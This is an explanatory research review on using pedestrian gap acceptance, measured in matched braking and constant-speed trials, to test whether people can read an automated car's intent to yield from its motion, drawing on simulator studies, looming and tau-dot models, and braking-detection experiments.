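# Gap acceptance as a test of whether pedestrians can read an automated vehicle's intent from its motion

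## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A person stands at the kerb of a narrow residential street, waiting to cross at an unmarked crossing. A car with nobody in the driver's seat is coming from the right at 25 km/h, about 40 metres away. With a human driver, the person might look for a glance, a nod or a wave, but here they have only the car's movement to go by. At that distance, a car that has just begun to brake gently looks much like one holding its speed.

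Such encounters are already routine in parts of the United States. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has 13 operating areas there. The company has paused freeway driving, but its cars still drive on ordinary streets where people cross on foot. The scene also closely resembles one that Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) built in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds for *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*. Their 30 participants crossed a simulated one-lane road, 4.2 metres wide, by physically walking. In some trials, a driverless blue saloon started 41.6 metres away at 25 km/h.

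Gap acceptance is traffic researchers' term for the decision to step out in front of an approaching vehicle instead of waiting for it to pass. The question is whether that decision can show that a person has understood, from the movement alone, that a driverless car is going to let them cross. "Intent" here means the manoeuvre that the car's driving software has selected and will carry out unless something changes, and it doesn't imply that the car has a mind. In an experiment, the researchers know the intent because they programmed the approach, but they have to find out how the pedestrian interpreted it.

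### Gaps and time to arrival

Time to arrival (TTA) is the distance between the car and the crossing point, divided by the car's current speed:

TTA = d / v

At 25 km/h a car covers 6.9 metres a second, so a car 41.6 metres away has a time to arrival of 6 seconds. Many authors, including Tian and colleagues, call this quantity time to collision. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) also uses that name and gives the same formula. The calculation treats the car's speed at one instant as constant, so the result is always too short for a braking car.

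*Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of pedestrians facing automated truck platoons, points out that whether a gap is objectively safe depends on how the time to arrival compares with the time the person needs to reach the far side. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a 4.2-metre lane takes about 3 seconds to cross. A person who steps out when the car is 6 seconds away has about 3 seconds to spare. If the car is only 3 seconds away, there is no margin unless it slows down.

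People differ in the margin they want, and the same person does not always make the same choice. Researchers therefore describe a group by the share of crossing opportunities it accepts at each time to arrival. That share rises as the time gets longer, and the critical gap is the time to arrival at which it reaches one half. Terms and definitions vary across the literature. *Wait or cross?* defines the critical gap as a time at which a pedestrian would not attempt to cross, while *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* uses "acceptance gap" for the smallest gap that pedestrians still accept. Both definitions describe a personal threshold, which nobody can observe directly, but researchers can estimate the 50% point from records of who crossed and who waited.

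The Leeds data give a rough example. When the car held its speed, hardly anyone crossed at a starting time to arrival of 3 seconds. At 6 seconds and 25 km/h, people crossed in 32 of 60 trials (two for each of 30 participants). The critical gap for that group at that speed must therefore be between 3 and 6 seconds, probably closer to 6.

### Yielding and the signals that go with it

Yielding means slowing or stopping so that the pedestrian can cross first. A car that slows for a speed bump is therefore not yielding, though it may look the same from the kerb. A car can also yield without stopping. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* describes an encounter in which the time to arrival was 2.9 seconds when the pedestrian entered the car's path and 2.1 seconds when the pedestrian left it, and suggests that human drivers try to keep this time above some minimum while a person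 is in front of them.

For the difference between braking and, say, waving someone across, the clearest definitions come from Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*. They start from what a piece of behaviour does. It can achieve something for the road user's own movement or perception, as steering and looking do. It can signal something about that movement or perception to others, or request something of them, and it can express thanks or annoyance. On this basis they define two forms of communication:

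- Implicit communication affects the road user's own movement or perception, and others can at the same time interpret it as a signal or a request. Decelerating to show that one will yield is their example.
- Explicit communication leaves the road user's own movement and perception as they were, and others can interpret it as a signal or a request. Hand gestures, the horn and vehicle lights belong here.

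Under both definitions, behaviour counts as an implicit signal if an observer can read something from it, even if nobody meant to communicate. The definitions can therefore be applied to machines. A car that brakes only because its software has predicted a collision still produces an implicit signal.

Researchers disagree about whether eye contact is an implicit or an explicit signal. Markkula and colleagues count a driver's look towards a pedestrian as implicit, because looking is also how the driver sees. Tian and colleagues cite the same framework but list eye contact among the explicit signals. The disagreement does not matter for most driverless cars, because their sensors do not visibly turn towards what they detect. As Markkula and colleagues observe, the only implicit signals such a car can give are its movements. An external display, or external human-machine interface (eHMI), is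 a light, text or symbol on the outside of an automated vehicle that shows people what the vehicle is doing or will do. It is an explicit signal.

### The comparison

The test compares two approaches by the same car, which begin at the same distance and speed and so with the same time to arrival. In one, the car brakes and stops short of the pedestrian. In the other, the matched constant-speed trial, it drives past without slowing. If people accept a gap in front of the braking car that they refuse in front of the other, and step out before the braking car has stopped, they have used its motion, because nothing else distinguishes the two approaches.

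The 3-second trials at Leeds match what this reasoning predicts. The car started 20.75 metres away at 25 km/h, and further away at 40 and 55 km/h to keep the time gap at 3 seconds. Hardly anybody crossed at any of these speeds when the car didn't slow down, but everybody crossed when it braked.

The result that everybody crossed is weaker evidence than it sounds, which is why the test needs the condition about stopping. The car stopped 2.5 metres from the participant, and the count includes people who waited until then to cross. Those people could see that the car had stopped, so they did not need to predict that it would. A crossing that begins while the car is still moving is better evidence, because the person acted before the car had finished stopping. Tian and colleagues saw more of these early crossings when the car slowed gently from the start than when it kept its speed for a while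 and then braked harder.

A car that holds a constant speed may also be signalling its intent. Markkula and colleagues list an unchanged speed among the behaviours by which a road user indicates that it will go first, so some of the people who refuse the gap may be reading that signal correctly. The comparison is still valid, because understanding that a car will not give way is also a reading of its motion. However, the difference between the two trials cannot be attributed entirely to the braking.

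### When the gap is large enough anyway

The comparison works well with a 3-second gap because almost nobody would cross if the car didn't brake. It works less well at 6 seconds, since a person may cross because the gap is large, without having judged the car's intent.

Tian and colleagues separated early crossings, begun before there was visible evidence of braking, from late ones. When the car started 6 seconds away at 25 km/h, there were 31 early crossings if it braked gently from the outset, 31 if it braked late, and 32 if it never braked. The counts were less even at higher speeds (44, 44 and 37 at 55 km/h), but the differences in early crossing between the three kinds of approach were not statistically significant. So about half of the 60 crossings in front of the gently braking car at 25 km/h would very likely have happened whatever the car did, and they shouldn't be counted as proof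 that people understood the braking.

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, distinguish gap acceptance from yielding acceptance. Gap acceptance concerns whether a pedestrian has enough time to cross, while yielding acceptance concerns how soon the pedestrian crosses when the car is giving way. Approach speed appears to have opposite effects in the two cases. Some studies find that, for the same time to arrival, people accept gaps more often in front of faster cars, whereas with a yielding car, a lower approach speed is associated with earlier crossing. This difference would be surprising if pedestrians made the same judgement in both cases.

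Removing the early crossings does not prove that the remaining pedestrians read the car's intent, because braking also changes the time to arrival. In the gentlest braking in the Leeds experiment, the car slows at 0.62 m/s² from 25 km/h, starting 6 seconds away. After 3 seconds, a car that holds its speed is 3 seconds away. The braking car has about 23.6 metres left and is moving at about 5.1 metres a second, so its time to arrival at that speed is 4.6 seconds. That time keeps falling to about 3 seconds, then climbs without limit as the car comes to rest. A pedestrian who attends only to the momentary time to arrival, and has no notion that cars ever give way, would still find the braking car a better opportunity than the one holding its speed, and might well step out before it stopped.

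Such a person has used the car's motion without reading its intent. Tian and colleagues also note that the collision risk people perceive at each moment could, in principle, trigger a crossing without any inference about what the vehicle will do next. Comparing braking and constant-speed trials can show fairly directly whether people use motion. Showing that they understand intent takes further evidence, such as asking them what they think the car is doing, and their answers do not always match their crossings. The answers also need careful interpretation, because Tzigieras (2025) found that people judging whether an approaching car is stopping rely on its speed and time to arrival as well as its deceleration.

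### Two lines of research, and the people who would use the test

The gap acceptance measure comes from traffic psychologists, who have spent decades studying which gaps pedestrians accept when human-driven vehicles approach, and how this varies with age, waiting time, group size, number of lanes, weather and much else. Most of that work describes the car by how many seconds it will take to arrive. In *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*, Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues (2019) wrote that nobody had systematically explored changing vehicle trajectories as a form of non-verbal communication. Their evidence, from simulated and real traffic, suggested that changes in time to arrival can be powerful signals between drivers and pedestrians.

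Roboticists ask how a robot should move so that an onlooker can work out its goal early, and they call such motion legible. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025), for example, combines the two lines of research. Its planner uses a model of the pedestrian to choose how strongly the car's braking should signal that it is yielding. For small, ambiguous gaps, the planner chooses pronounced signals. As the starting gap grows, the pedestrian is more likely to cross anyway, so the planner signals less, and in some cases with a large gap it adds no signal. The 6-second trials pose the same difficulty, because when the gap alone is enough to get people to cross, the braking adds little and a crossing gives little information about whether pedestrians understood it.

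Developers of automated vehicles are the most obvious users of the test. They can use matched trials to compare ways of braking and see which gets people across before the car has stopped. A car that people misread loses time at every crossing, and at worst someone steps out in front of one that is not going to stop. Developers also train and test their software against simulated pedestrians, and Wang and colleagues warn that unrealistic ones leave a system unprepared for real pedestrians and could lead it to respond dangerously in critical situations. Gap-acceptance data are one way to check whether a simulated pedestrian behaves like a real one.

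Safety assessors and regulators have a newer reason to be interested in the test. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate its safety through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator's request for comments on the draft, lists among its contents a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and requirements for the manufacturer's testing system and environment. Trials in which pedestrians respond to a braking car could supply part of the evidence for a safety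 case.

Such tests would have to be larger and more varied than most laboratory studies. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for how to read one paragraph of the rules, calls for tests to capture a sufficiently broad range of other road users' real-world behaviour and characteristics, and encourages manufacturers to justify their number of participants by calculation. The Leeds participants were 30 healthy adults who had lived in the United Kingdom within the previous year. Their average age was 31, and the youngest was 20.

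## Measuring which gaps people accept from a car that does not slow down

A matched constant-speed trial shows how many people would have crossed anyway, but only for one distance and one speed. To decide which distances and speeds are worth testing, the researcher needs a baseline, which is the share of people who cross at each time to arrival when the car never slows down.

*On the relationship between pedestrian gap acceptance and time to arrival estimates* (Petzoldt, 2014) cites street observations by Cohen, Dearnaley and Hansel from 1955. About half of the pedestrians they observed accepted a gap of 4 to 5 seconds, and almost nobody crossed when the gap was 2.5 seconds or less.

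### Fitting the curve

To measure a baseline, a researcher shows each participant a car at constant speed many times over, varies the time to arrival, and notes whether the person crosses or waits. Because people are not consistent, researchers fit a probability instead of a fixed cut-off. They usually choose the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (TTA − a)))

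Here a is the critical gap, at which the probability is one half, and b sets how steeply the probability rises around that gap. The pedestrian model in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* uses a = 5 seconds and b = 1.2 per second, which approximate the results of earlier studies. For a car 3 seconds away, the exponent is −1.2 × (3 − 5) = 2.4. Since exp(2.4) is about 11, the probability is about 1/(1 + 11), or 8%. The same calculation gives 23% at 4 seconds, 50% at 5, 77% at 6 and 92% at 7.

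The curve shows how many more people braking could persuade to cross at each gap. Out of 60 people, about 5 would cross at a 3-second gap in front of a car that holds its speed, so braking could persuade the other 55. At a 6-second gap, about 46 would cross anyway, so braking could add only 14 even if everyone understood it perfectly.

The curve also gives an estimate of how much braking increases crossing simply by lengthening the time to arrival. When the gently braking Leeds car was 4.6 seconds away and the matching constant-speed car was 3 seconds away, the curve predicts that 38% of people would accept the first gap and 8% the second. The comparison is rough, because people can reconsider from moment to moment, but it suggests how much crossing can differ without pedestrians reading the car's intent.

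Coefficients from another study are good enough for planning a test but not for judging its result. In a doctoral thesis at Leeds, *Psychological Mechanisms in Pedestrian Road Crossing Behaviour*, Tian (2023) analysed 4,270 trials in which 60 people aged 19 to 34 could walk across a simulated lane between two cars travelling at the same constant speed. The table compares the worked curve with the share who crossed.

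| Time gap | Worked curve | Tian, 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 3 s | 8% | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| 4 s | 23% | 45% | 48% | 59% |
| 5 s | 50% | 69% | 75% | 83% |

At 3 seconds, about three times as many people crossed as the curve predicts. In the Leeds braking experiment, the curve predicts that 77% would cross in front of the constant-speed car at 6 seconds and 25 km/h, but only 53% did. Anyone running the test has to measure the baseline with the same participants, road and task as the braking trials.

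Another reason to use the same participants is that two separate groups could easily differ in their mix of thresholds, and that difference would look like an effect of braking. When Tian fitted one curve to everybody, its steepness was 1.26 per second, close to the 1.2 above. When the model allowed for differences between participants, the steepness rose to 3.24. Individuals are fairly consistent, but their thresholds differ, so averaging their steep curves produces a gentle one. At the group's 50% point, some people will almost certainly go and others will almost certainly stay.

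### Faster cars, shorter gaps

At 5 seconds, acceptance in the table rises from 69% at 25 mph to 83% at 35 mph. Many experiments have found this effect of speed when times to arrival are equal.

Distance cannot fully explain which gaps pedestrians accept. In Tian's data, a 3-second gap at 35 mph and a 4-second gap at 25 mph both put the car about 45 metres away (46.9 and 44.7), yet 28% crossed in the first case and 45% in the second. A faster car with the same time to arrival is further away, which led some researchers to conclude that pedestrians go by distance.

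Street studies often find the opposite effect of speed. Theofilatos, Ziakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *To cross or not to cross?*, pooled results from mid-block crossings and found that each unit of extra speed lowered the odds of crossing by 10%. Some of the disagreement may come from whether a study holds distance or time constant. Petzoldt describes a study, published by Moore in 1953, that observed pedestrians facing a vehicle about 60 feet (18 metres) away. Around 75% crossed if it was doing 5 to 10 mph, but only 25% if it was doing 20 to 25 mph. People are therefore warier of the faster car when the distances are equal. The speed effect appears when the times are equal, and the test requires matching by time.

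Petzoldt suspected that people do try to judge time but get it wrong. In his first experiment, students watched 3-second clips of a virtual car approaching at 30 or 50 km/h. The screen went blank when the car was between 1 and 5 seconds away. In one task, the students pressed a key to show whether they would have crossed at that moment. In the other, they pressed the space bar when they thought the car would have reached a white line on the road. Petzoldt then fitted a separate logistic curve for each speed and each of the 48 students with usable data.

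The average critical gap was 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h and 2.98 seconds at 50 km/h. The students also judged that the faster car would take longer to arrive than the slower one when their true times to arrival were equal. Petzoldt therefore refitted the curves using each student's own estimate instead of the true time to arrival. The critical gaps became 3.80 and 3.70 seconds, and the effect of speed almost disappeared.

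In his second experiment, he showed real footage, shot on an airfield taxiway, to two groups of 22 people, one aged 20 to 45 and the other 65 to 80. When he used the estimates, the speed effect shrank to less than a sixth of its original size but did not disappear.

The result is suggestive but weaker than the near-identical averages make it look. In the first experiment, critical gaps varied almost three times as much between students when measured in estimated time as when measured in true time. The statistics he reports are consistent with a remaining difference of about 0.6 seconds, as large as the original effect. The estimates also predicted individual choices less well than the true times did. If people used those estimates to decide, one would expect the estimates to predict better, unless a single press of a space bar is a poor record of what someone perceived.

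Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model*, raise another doubt about whether people base gap acceptance on their estimates of when the vehicle will arrive. They point to an experiment by Beggiato, Witzlack and Krems (2017), in which speed affected arrival estimates and gap acceptance differently. Vehicle size also changed the arrival estimates, but not which gaps people accepted.

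Researchers should pilot their test gaps in the actual setting to make sure they range from nearly always refused to nearly always accepted. Petzoldt could not calculate a threshold for three students because they refused every gap up to 5 seconds. When pre-tests with the real footage suggested that people would refuse most of those gaps, he changed the range to between 3 and 10 seconds. He also notes that people are usually more cautious when they really walk than when they press a button, so walking trials need a baseline measured by walking.

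### Looming

A different explanation does without any estimate of time. As a car approaches, its image in the observer's eye grows, and looming is the rate of that growth. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, give the geometry for somebody standing in front of the car. A car of width W at distance Z fills an angle of 2 × arctan(W / 2Z). If it approaches at speed v, that angle grows at

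looming = W × v / (Z² + W²/4)

When the car is many widths away, the term W²/4 hardly matters. The distance Z equals v × TTA, so

looming ≈ W × v / (v × TTA)² = W / (v × TTA²)

At a given time to arrival, looming is inversely proportional to speed. A faster car is farther away, and the extra distance reduces looming more than the extra speed increases it. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 3 seconds away, looming is about 0.029 radians (1.7 degrees) a second at 25 km/h and 0.013 radians (0.75 degrees) a second at 55 km/h. The faster car doesn't loom as strongly as the slower one does at 3 seconds until it is about 2 seconds away.

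Moore's observation and the speed effect are consistent if looming makes people wait. A faster car looms more than a slower one at the same distance, so people wait, but it looms less at the same time gap, so they cross.

If a person accepts any gap below a fixed level of looming, the formula also predicts that the critical gap is inversely proportional to the square root of speed. From Petzoldt's 3.57 seconds at 30 km/h, that rule predicts 2.77 seconds at 50 km/h. A pure distance rule predicts 2.14 seconds, and a pure time rule predicts no change. His students' critical gap at 50 km/h was 2.98 seconds, so the looming rule comes closest but overstates the effect of speed.

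In a 2022 paper, Tian and colleagues tested looming on the Leeds data and on data from an earlier experiment by Lobjois and Cavallo, in which cars travelled at 40 and 60 km/h. Tian's thesis gives the same analysis in full. In both datasets, the logarithm of the odds of crossing fell in nearly a straight line as the logarithm of looming rose, and the line accounted for about 98% of the variation between conditions. The slopes were almost the same, at −2.0 and −2.1, so doubling the looming cuts the odds of crossing to about a quarter. The looming level at which half the people crossed differed more, at roughly 0.011 radians a second in one experiment and 0.015 in the other.

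A model with looming alone also fitted the individual Leeds decisions better than one with speed and time gap as separate factors, and with one fewer parameter. This is good evidence that looming describes the decisions compactly. It is harder to establish that pedestrians respond to looming itself, because in constant-speed trials it is determined by the car's width, speed and time to arrival, and some other combination of the three might fit the decisions equally well. Tian cautions that looming may not be enough to explain decisions in front of a decelerating car.

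The looming account changes how much slowing alone makes people more willing to cross in front of a braking car. After 3 seconds of gentle braking, the Leeds car is 4.6 seconds away and travelling at only 18 km/h. A slow car looms more than a fast one at the same time to arrival, so the Leeds car looms about as much as a car 4 seconds away at a steady 25 km/h. On the worked curve, the share of people who would cross with no idea that the car was yielding falls from 38% to about 22%. So the number of crossings a researcher can attribute to reading intent depends partly on which cue people use.

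### Perceptual bias or sensible adaptation

Petzoldt explains the speed effect as an error in judging time. People aim for a similar time gap at every speed but end up with a shorter one in front of faster cars. In the Leeds data, of the people who took a 3-second gap, 80% at 25 mph and 91% at 35 mph had not reached the far side when the next car was due. They did not walk any faster to make up for the short gap.

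Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, question whether people's tendency to accept more gaps from faster cars is a bias, since it is a mistake only if they could do better with the same eyesight. They used reinforcement learning to find the best behavior for a simulated pedestrian that sees an approaching car imprecisely. The simulated pedestrian came to accept more gaps from faster cars, much as people do.

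The two readings overlap, since imprecise vision may be what distorts people's estimates of time. They differ on whether the pedestrian could use a better strategy. The simulation does not settle this, because Wang and colleagues also gave the simulated pedestrian a dislike of looming, which would favour faster cars even if its vision were perfect. An experiment in which people learn the true arrival time after each trial could help. If the speed effect faded with practice, the case for calling it an error would be stronger.

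A researcher testing whether people read braking does not need to settle the question if the braking and constant-speed trials start at the same speed. Fitting one curve to trials from several speeds is riskier. In the Leeds data, the critical gap drops from about 4.2 seconds at 25 mph to 3.7 at 35 mph, so people would tend to reject a 4-second gap from a car at a steady 25 mph but accept it at a steady 35 mph.

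### Age, vehicle size and waiting

In Petzoldt's second experiment, the older group wanted gaps about 1.6 seconds longer than the younger group did at 30 km/h, but the two groups accepted practically the same gaps at 50 km/h. An age correction measured at one speed would therefore be wrong at another.

Age may also flatten the curve. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* reports that older adults discriminated less between gaps than younger adults did, taking more of the small ones and fewer of the large ones. Older participants need their own baseline because they may take some short gaps that almost no 25-year-old would.

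Larger vehicles generally make people more cautious. In *Time to Arrival Estimates, (Pedestrian) Gap Acceptance and the Size Arrival Effect*, Petzoldt, Hoang-Sen Ngoc and Bogda showed 27 students a virtual truck, bus, van, two cars and a motorcycle. The students tended to expect the larger vehicles to arrive sooner and to want longer gaps in front of them. The looming formula predicts this because width is in the numerator, so a vehicle twice as wide needs a gap about 40% longer to loom equally.

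The motorcycle was by far the smallest vehicle, but at 50 km/h the students wanted a longer gap in front of it than in front of either car. They also rated it more dangerous and threatening than every other vehicle except the truck. Petzoldt and colleagues suggest that perceived threat may matter as well as size, though the two usually go together and their experiment could not separate them. A driverless car with conspicuous roof sensors might seem more or less threatening than an ordinary car of the same width, so the baseline trials should use the same vehicle as the braking trials.

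Studies disagree about how waiting affects the gaps people accept. Some report that people become impatient and take shorter gaps. Theofilatos and colleagues found that each attempt to cross multiplied the odds of crossing by more than 16. In *Pedestrian gap acceptance for mid block street crossing*, Yannis, Papadimitriou and Theofilatos (2013) filmed a street in Athens and found that waiting time also affected whether people crossed. But the 2024 paper by Tian and colleagues lists several studies in which the people who waited were more careful. People willing to take a 3-second gap cross early, so after a few cars only the cautious are left at the kerb. Differences in behaviour after a long wait may therefore reflect who is left more than the effect of waiting.

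This kind of selection also makes published figures hard to compare. In *Wait or cross?*, 603 people watched an average of five gaps between automated trucks before crossing, and the gaps they accepted averaged 5.35 seconds. This average is not a critical gap, because it leaves out every gap they refused and depends on which gaps appeared between the trucks.

Tian and colleagues modelled people's decisions to cross a stream of cars using comparisons between gaps instead of waiting time. In a simulator, sixty participants faced sequences of gaps between cars travelling at 30 mph. The odds of accepting a gap fell by about 72% if it involved at least as much looming as the worst gap the person had already refused, and by about 39% if the next gap looked better. The model used the same coefficients for everyone, so part of the first effect may come from cautious people refusing similar gaps twice.

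A single car on an otherwise empty road gives the cleanest baseline, because people can compare it only with earlier trials, whose order the researcher can randomize. A stream of traffic is closer to a busy street but needs more care. The braking car and the matching constant-speed car should have the same gaps ahead of them and the same gap behind them. Otherwise, people may refuse to cross in front of one of them because of a car that has already passed.

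## Choosing how the car brakes, and what a pedestrian can see of it

Once there is a baseline, the researcher has to decide how the yielding car will slow down. A pedestrian might read its intent from when the braking starts, how hard it is and where the car comes to rest. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate D needs v² / 2D metres to stop, so for a given approach speed, any two of these fix the third. Researchers have also tried using the dip of the car's nose under braking and its sideways movement within the lane as signals.

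### How braking changes the time to arrival

A pedestrian can see a car's time to arrival without knowing its distance or speed. The cue is tau, the angle that the car's image fills divided by the rate at which that angle grows. For a car approaching head-on from many car widths away, tau almost exactly equals the time to arrival, Z / v, where Z is the car's distance and v is its speed. Tian and colleagues derive tau-dot, the rate at which tau changes, in an appendix to their paper on the Leeds experiment, drawing on Lee's 1976 theory of how drivers control their braking.

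At any moment the distance Z is shrinking at the rate v, and the speed v is shrinking at the rate D. Differentiating the quotient Z / v therefore gives

tau-dot = (−v × v + Z × D) / v² = Z × D / v² − 1

If the car holds its speed, D is zero and tau-dot is −1, meaning the time to arrival falls by one second every second.

Suppose that the car brakes steadily and will stop exactly at the pedestrian. Its stopping distance v² / 2D equals Z, so Z × D / v² is one half and tau-dot is −0.5. Tau-dot stays at −0.5 throughout, because the stopping distance and the remaining distance remain equal as the car slows. If the stopping distance is shorter than Z, the car will stop before reaching the pedestrian and tau-dot is above −0.5. A value between −1 and −0.5 means that the car is braking but will not stop in time unless it brakes harder.

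*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* points out that a car braking steadily to a stop at the pedestrian's position never offers a longer gap than its initial one until it has stopped. A car that begins 6 seconds away at its current speed is 4 seconds away after 4 seconds of such braking and 2 seconds away after 8. It stops after 12 seconds, and only then does the pedestrian have unlimited time to cross. A person who refused the 6-second gap and judged only by time to arrival would have no new reason to cross until the car stopped.

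A car that held its speed would be closer still, but a pedestrian who sees only the braking car can only compare the gap now with the gap a moment ago, and it is shrinking. That makes this kind of braking useful for the test. If somebody waits at first and then steps out while the car is still moving, time to arrival is a poor explanation, because the gap was larger when they chose to wait. However, a person whose choices vary from moment to moment might do this by chance.

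Looming doesn't encourage the pedestrian any earlier. It keeps rising while the car brakes, because the shrinking distance increases it more than the falling speed reduces it. For a car 1.8 metres wide that slows gently from 40 km/h and stops 2.5 metres short, looming peaks when the car is about 3.4 metres away, just over a second before it stops.

Tau-dot carries the information, but it is less certain that people use it. Tian and colleagues call tau a contentious cue and do not claim that it is the main one. The derivation also assumes that the car is coming straight at the observer, whereas somebody on the kerb sees it from slightly to one side, which matters more as the car gets close. Tau-dot describes only the present braking, which a driver or a machine can ease off, so a car with a value above −0.5 may still not stop.

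### Two ways to brake from 40 km/h

Two of the approaches in the Leeds experiment differ in when and how hard the car brakes. Both cars start 66.6 metres from the pedestrian at 40 km/h (11.1 metres a second), or 6 seconds away at that speed, and both stop 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The early-onset car slows at 0.96 m/s² from the beginning. The late-onset car holds its speed for 3.4 seconds, until it is 28.8 metres away, and then slows at 2.34 m/s².

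When the braking begins, tau-dot jumps from −1 to nearly the same value in both cases:

- early onset: 66.6 × 0.96 / 11.1² − 1 = −0.48
- late onset: 28.8 × 2.34 / 11.1² − 1 = −0.45

The likeness is no accident. A car that brakes steadily and stops m metres short has v² = 2D × (Z − m) at every point. Substituting that into the formula makes D cancel:

tau-dot = Z / (2 × (Z − m)) − 1

So at a given distance, tau-dot depends only on how far short the car will stop, not on how hard it brakes. The table gives both cars' speeds and times to arrival as they approach, calculated from the formulas above.

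| Distance left | Tau-dot | Early onset: braking for | Speed | Time to arrival | Late onset: braking for | Speed | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.7 m | −0.45 | 4.2 s | 26 km/h | 4.0 s | just begun | 40 km/h | 2.6 s |
| 12.4 m | −0.37 | 7.0 s | 16 km/h | 2.8 s | 1.8 s | 25 km/h | 1.8 s |
| 5.3 m | −0.06 | 9.1 s | 8 km/h | 2.3 s | 3.2 s | 13 km/h | 1.5 s |
| 2.5 m | stopped | 11.5 s | 0 | – | 4.7 s | 0 | – |

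At 12.4 metres the pedestrian sees the same tau-dot from both cars, but one has been braking for 7 seconds and the other for less than 2. If people need time to gather evidence, the early-onset car gives them far more time, and at Leeds more people did step out before that car had stopped than before the other had.

At every distance in the table, the early-onset car is slower and has a longer time to arrival. Either difference could make crossing more attractive, so the effect may not come from the extra time alone. Matching tau-dot removes one difference between the profiles but leaves these two.

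Early braking need not be gentle. If the car brakes at 2.34 m/s² as soon as it appears, 66.6 metres away, tau-dot is +0.26, so the time to arrival grows from the first instant. After two seconds the car is doing 23 km/h and is 7.6 seconds away, longer than the gap it started with. It could then brake more gently, at about 0.44 m/s², and stop at the same place. The drawback is that the whole approach takes about 16.5 seconds, compared with 11.5 for the gentle profile and 8.2 for the late one.

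### Stopping short of the crossing

The 2.5-metre margin at Leeds is small and affects the time to arrival only at the very end. Setting tau-dot to zero in the last formula gives Z = 2m, so the time to arrival stops falling when the car's distance from the pedestrian is twice its stopping margin. For the early-onset car, this happens at 5 metres, where the time to arrival reaches its minimum of 2.3 seconds. It rises back above the original 6 seconds only in the last half second, when the car has about 10 centimetres left to roll.

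If the same car stopped 10 metres short instead, it would need to brake only slightly harder, at about 1.09 m/s². But the time to arrival would reach its minimum of 4.3 seconds while the car was still 20 metres away and more than 4 seconds from stopping. After that, the time gap would visibly grow.

Risto and colleagues (2017) studied natural encounters between drivers and pedestrians on the street. According to the summary in Sripada (2020), *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent*, pedestrians were comfortable crossing when drivers began to slow early, lost a good deal of speed and stopped well short of the crosswalk. This is some evidence that the stopping place matters, but because those drivers did all three things together, the study can't show how much it contributed.

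Stopping further back may well make the car easier to understand, but it also makes crossing more attractive to people who haven't understood what the car will do. On the worked curve from the baseline trials, about 4% of people would accept a gap of 2.3 seconds and about 30% would accept 4.3 seconds, whatever they thought the car was going to do. A researcher who wants evidence about intent is therefore better off with a small margin, even if a developer would choose a larger one for the street.

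### Noticing that the car is braking

All of this assumes that the pedestrian notices the braking. Ackermann, Beggiato and colleagues (2019), in *Deceleration parameters and their applicability as informal communication signal*, showed people videos of approaching cars and timed how quickly they reported that the car was slowing down. People reacted faster when the car braked harder and when its initial speed was lower. Daylight made no significant difference. The effects of vehicle size and when the braking began depended mostly on the other conditions.

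Ackermann's doctoral dissertation, *Analysing Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction to Derive Implications for Automated Driving* (2019), describes what appear to be the same two experiments, with 33 and 25 participants. In the first, some of the cars sped up, and participants detected this so poorly that she left acceleration out of the later studies. Pedestrians may therefore not notice when a car accelerates to show that it will go first.

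In the 20 km/h trials, people reacted faster to braking that began late, but reaction times were measured from the start of braking, so this result doesn't by itself favor late braking. In the Leeds pair, the gentle braking starts 3.4 seconds earlier than the late braking. A pedestrian would notice the late braking first only if the gentle braking took more than 3.4 seconds longer to notice.

The greater danger is that pedestrians never notice the braking. Trommler, Ackermann and Krems report in *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users* that many participants in the earlier experiments failed to detect gentle, late braking from 40 km/h. In their own online study, 62 people watched cars that started at 20 or 40 km/h and either held their speed or braked at once, at 1.5 or 3.5 m/s². Participants were poor at recognising the gentler braking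 from 40 km/h.

Trommler and colleagues fitted these answers with a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two decisions. The rate of build-up was positive in five of the six conditions, so the evidence led towards the correct answer. It was negative for gentle braking from 40 km/h, which means that these viewers tended to conclude that the car was holding its speed, and were not just slow to see the braking. The early-onset car at Leeds brakes even more gently, at 0.96 m/s² from the same speed.

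In the same study, people recognised braking better at 20 km/h than at 40 km/h, but at the lower speed they were also more likely to say that a car was braking when it wasn't. They may have done better partly because they were readier to answer "braking" when a car was slow. An experiment that shows only braking cars can't separate this readiness from a better ability to detect braking.

Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, cite a similar result from Schmidt and colleagues. Most participants in that study could tell whether a nearby car was braking from 15 km/h, but not whether a more distant one was braking from 40 km/h. This result is not surprising, because people perceive acceleration poorly and seem to infer it from changes in speed. After one second of braking, the early-onset Leeds car has slowed from 40 to 36.5 km/h.

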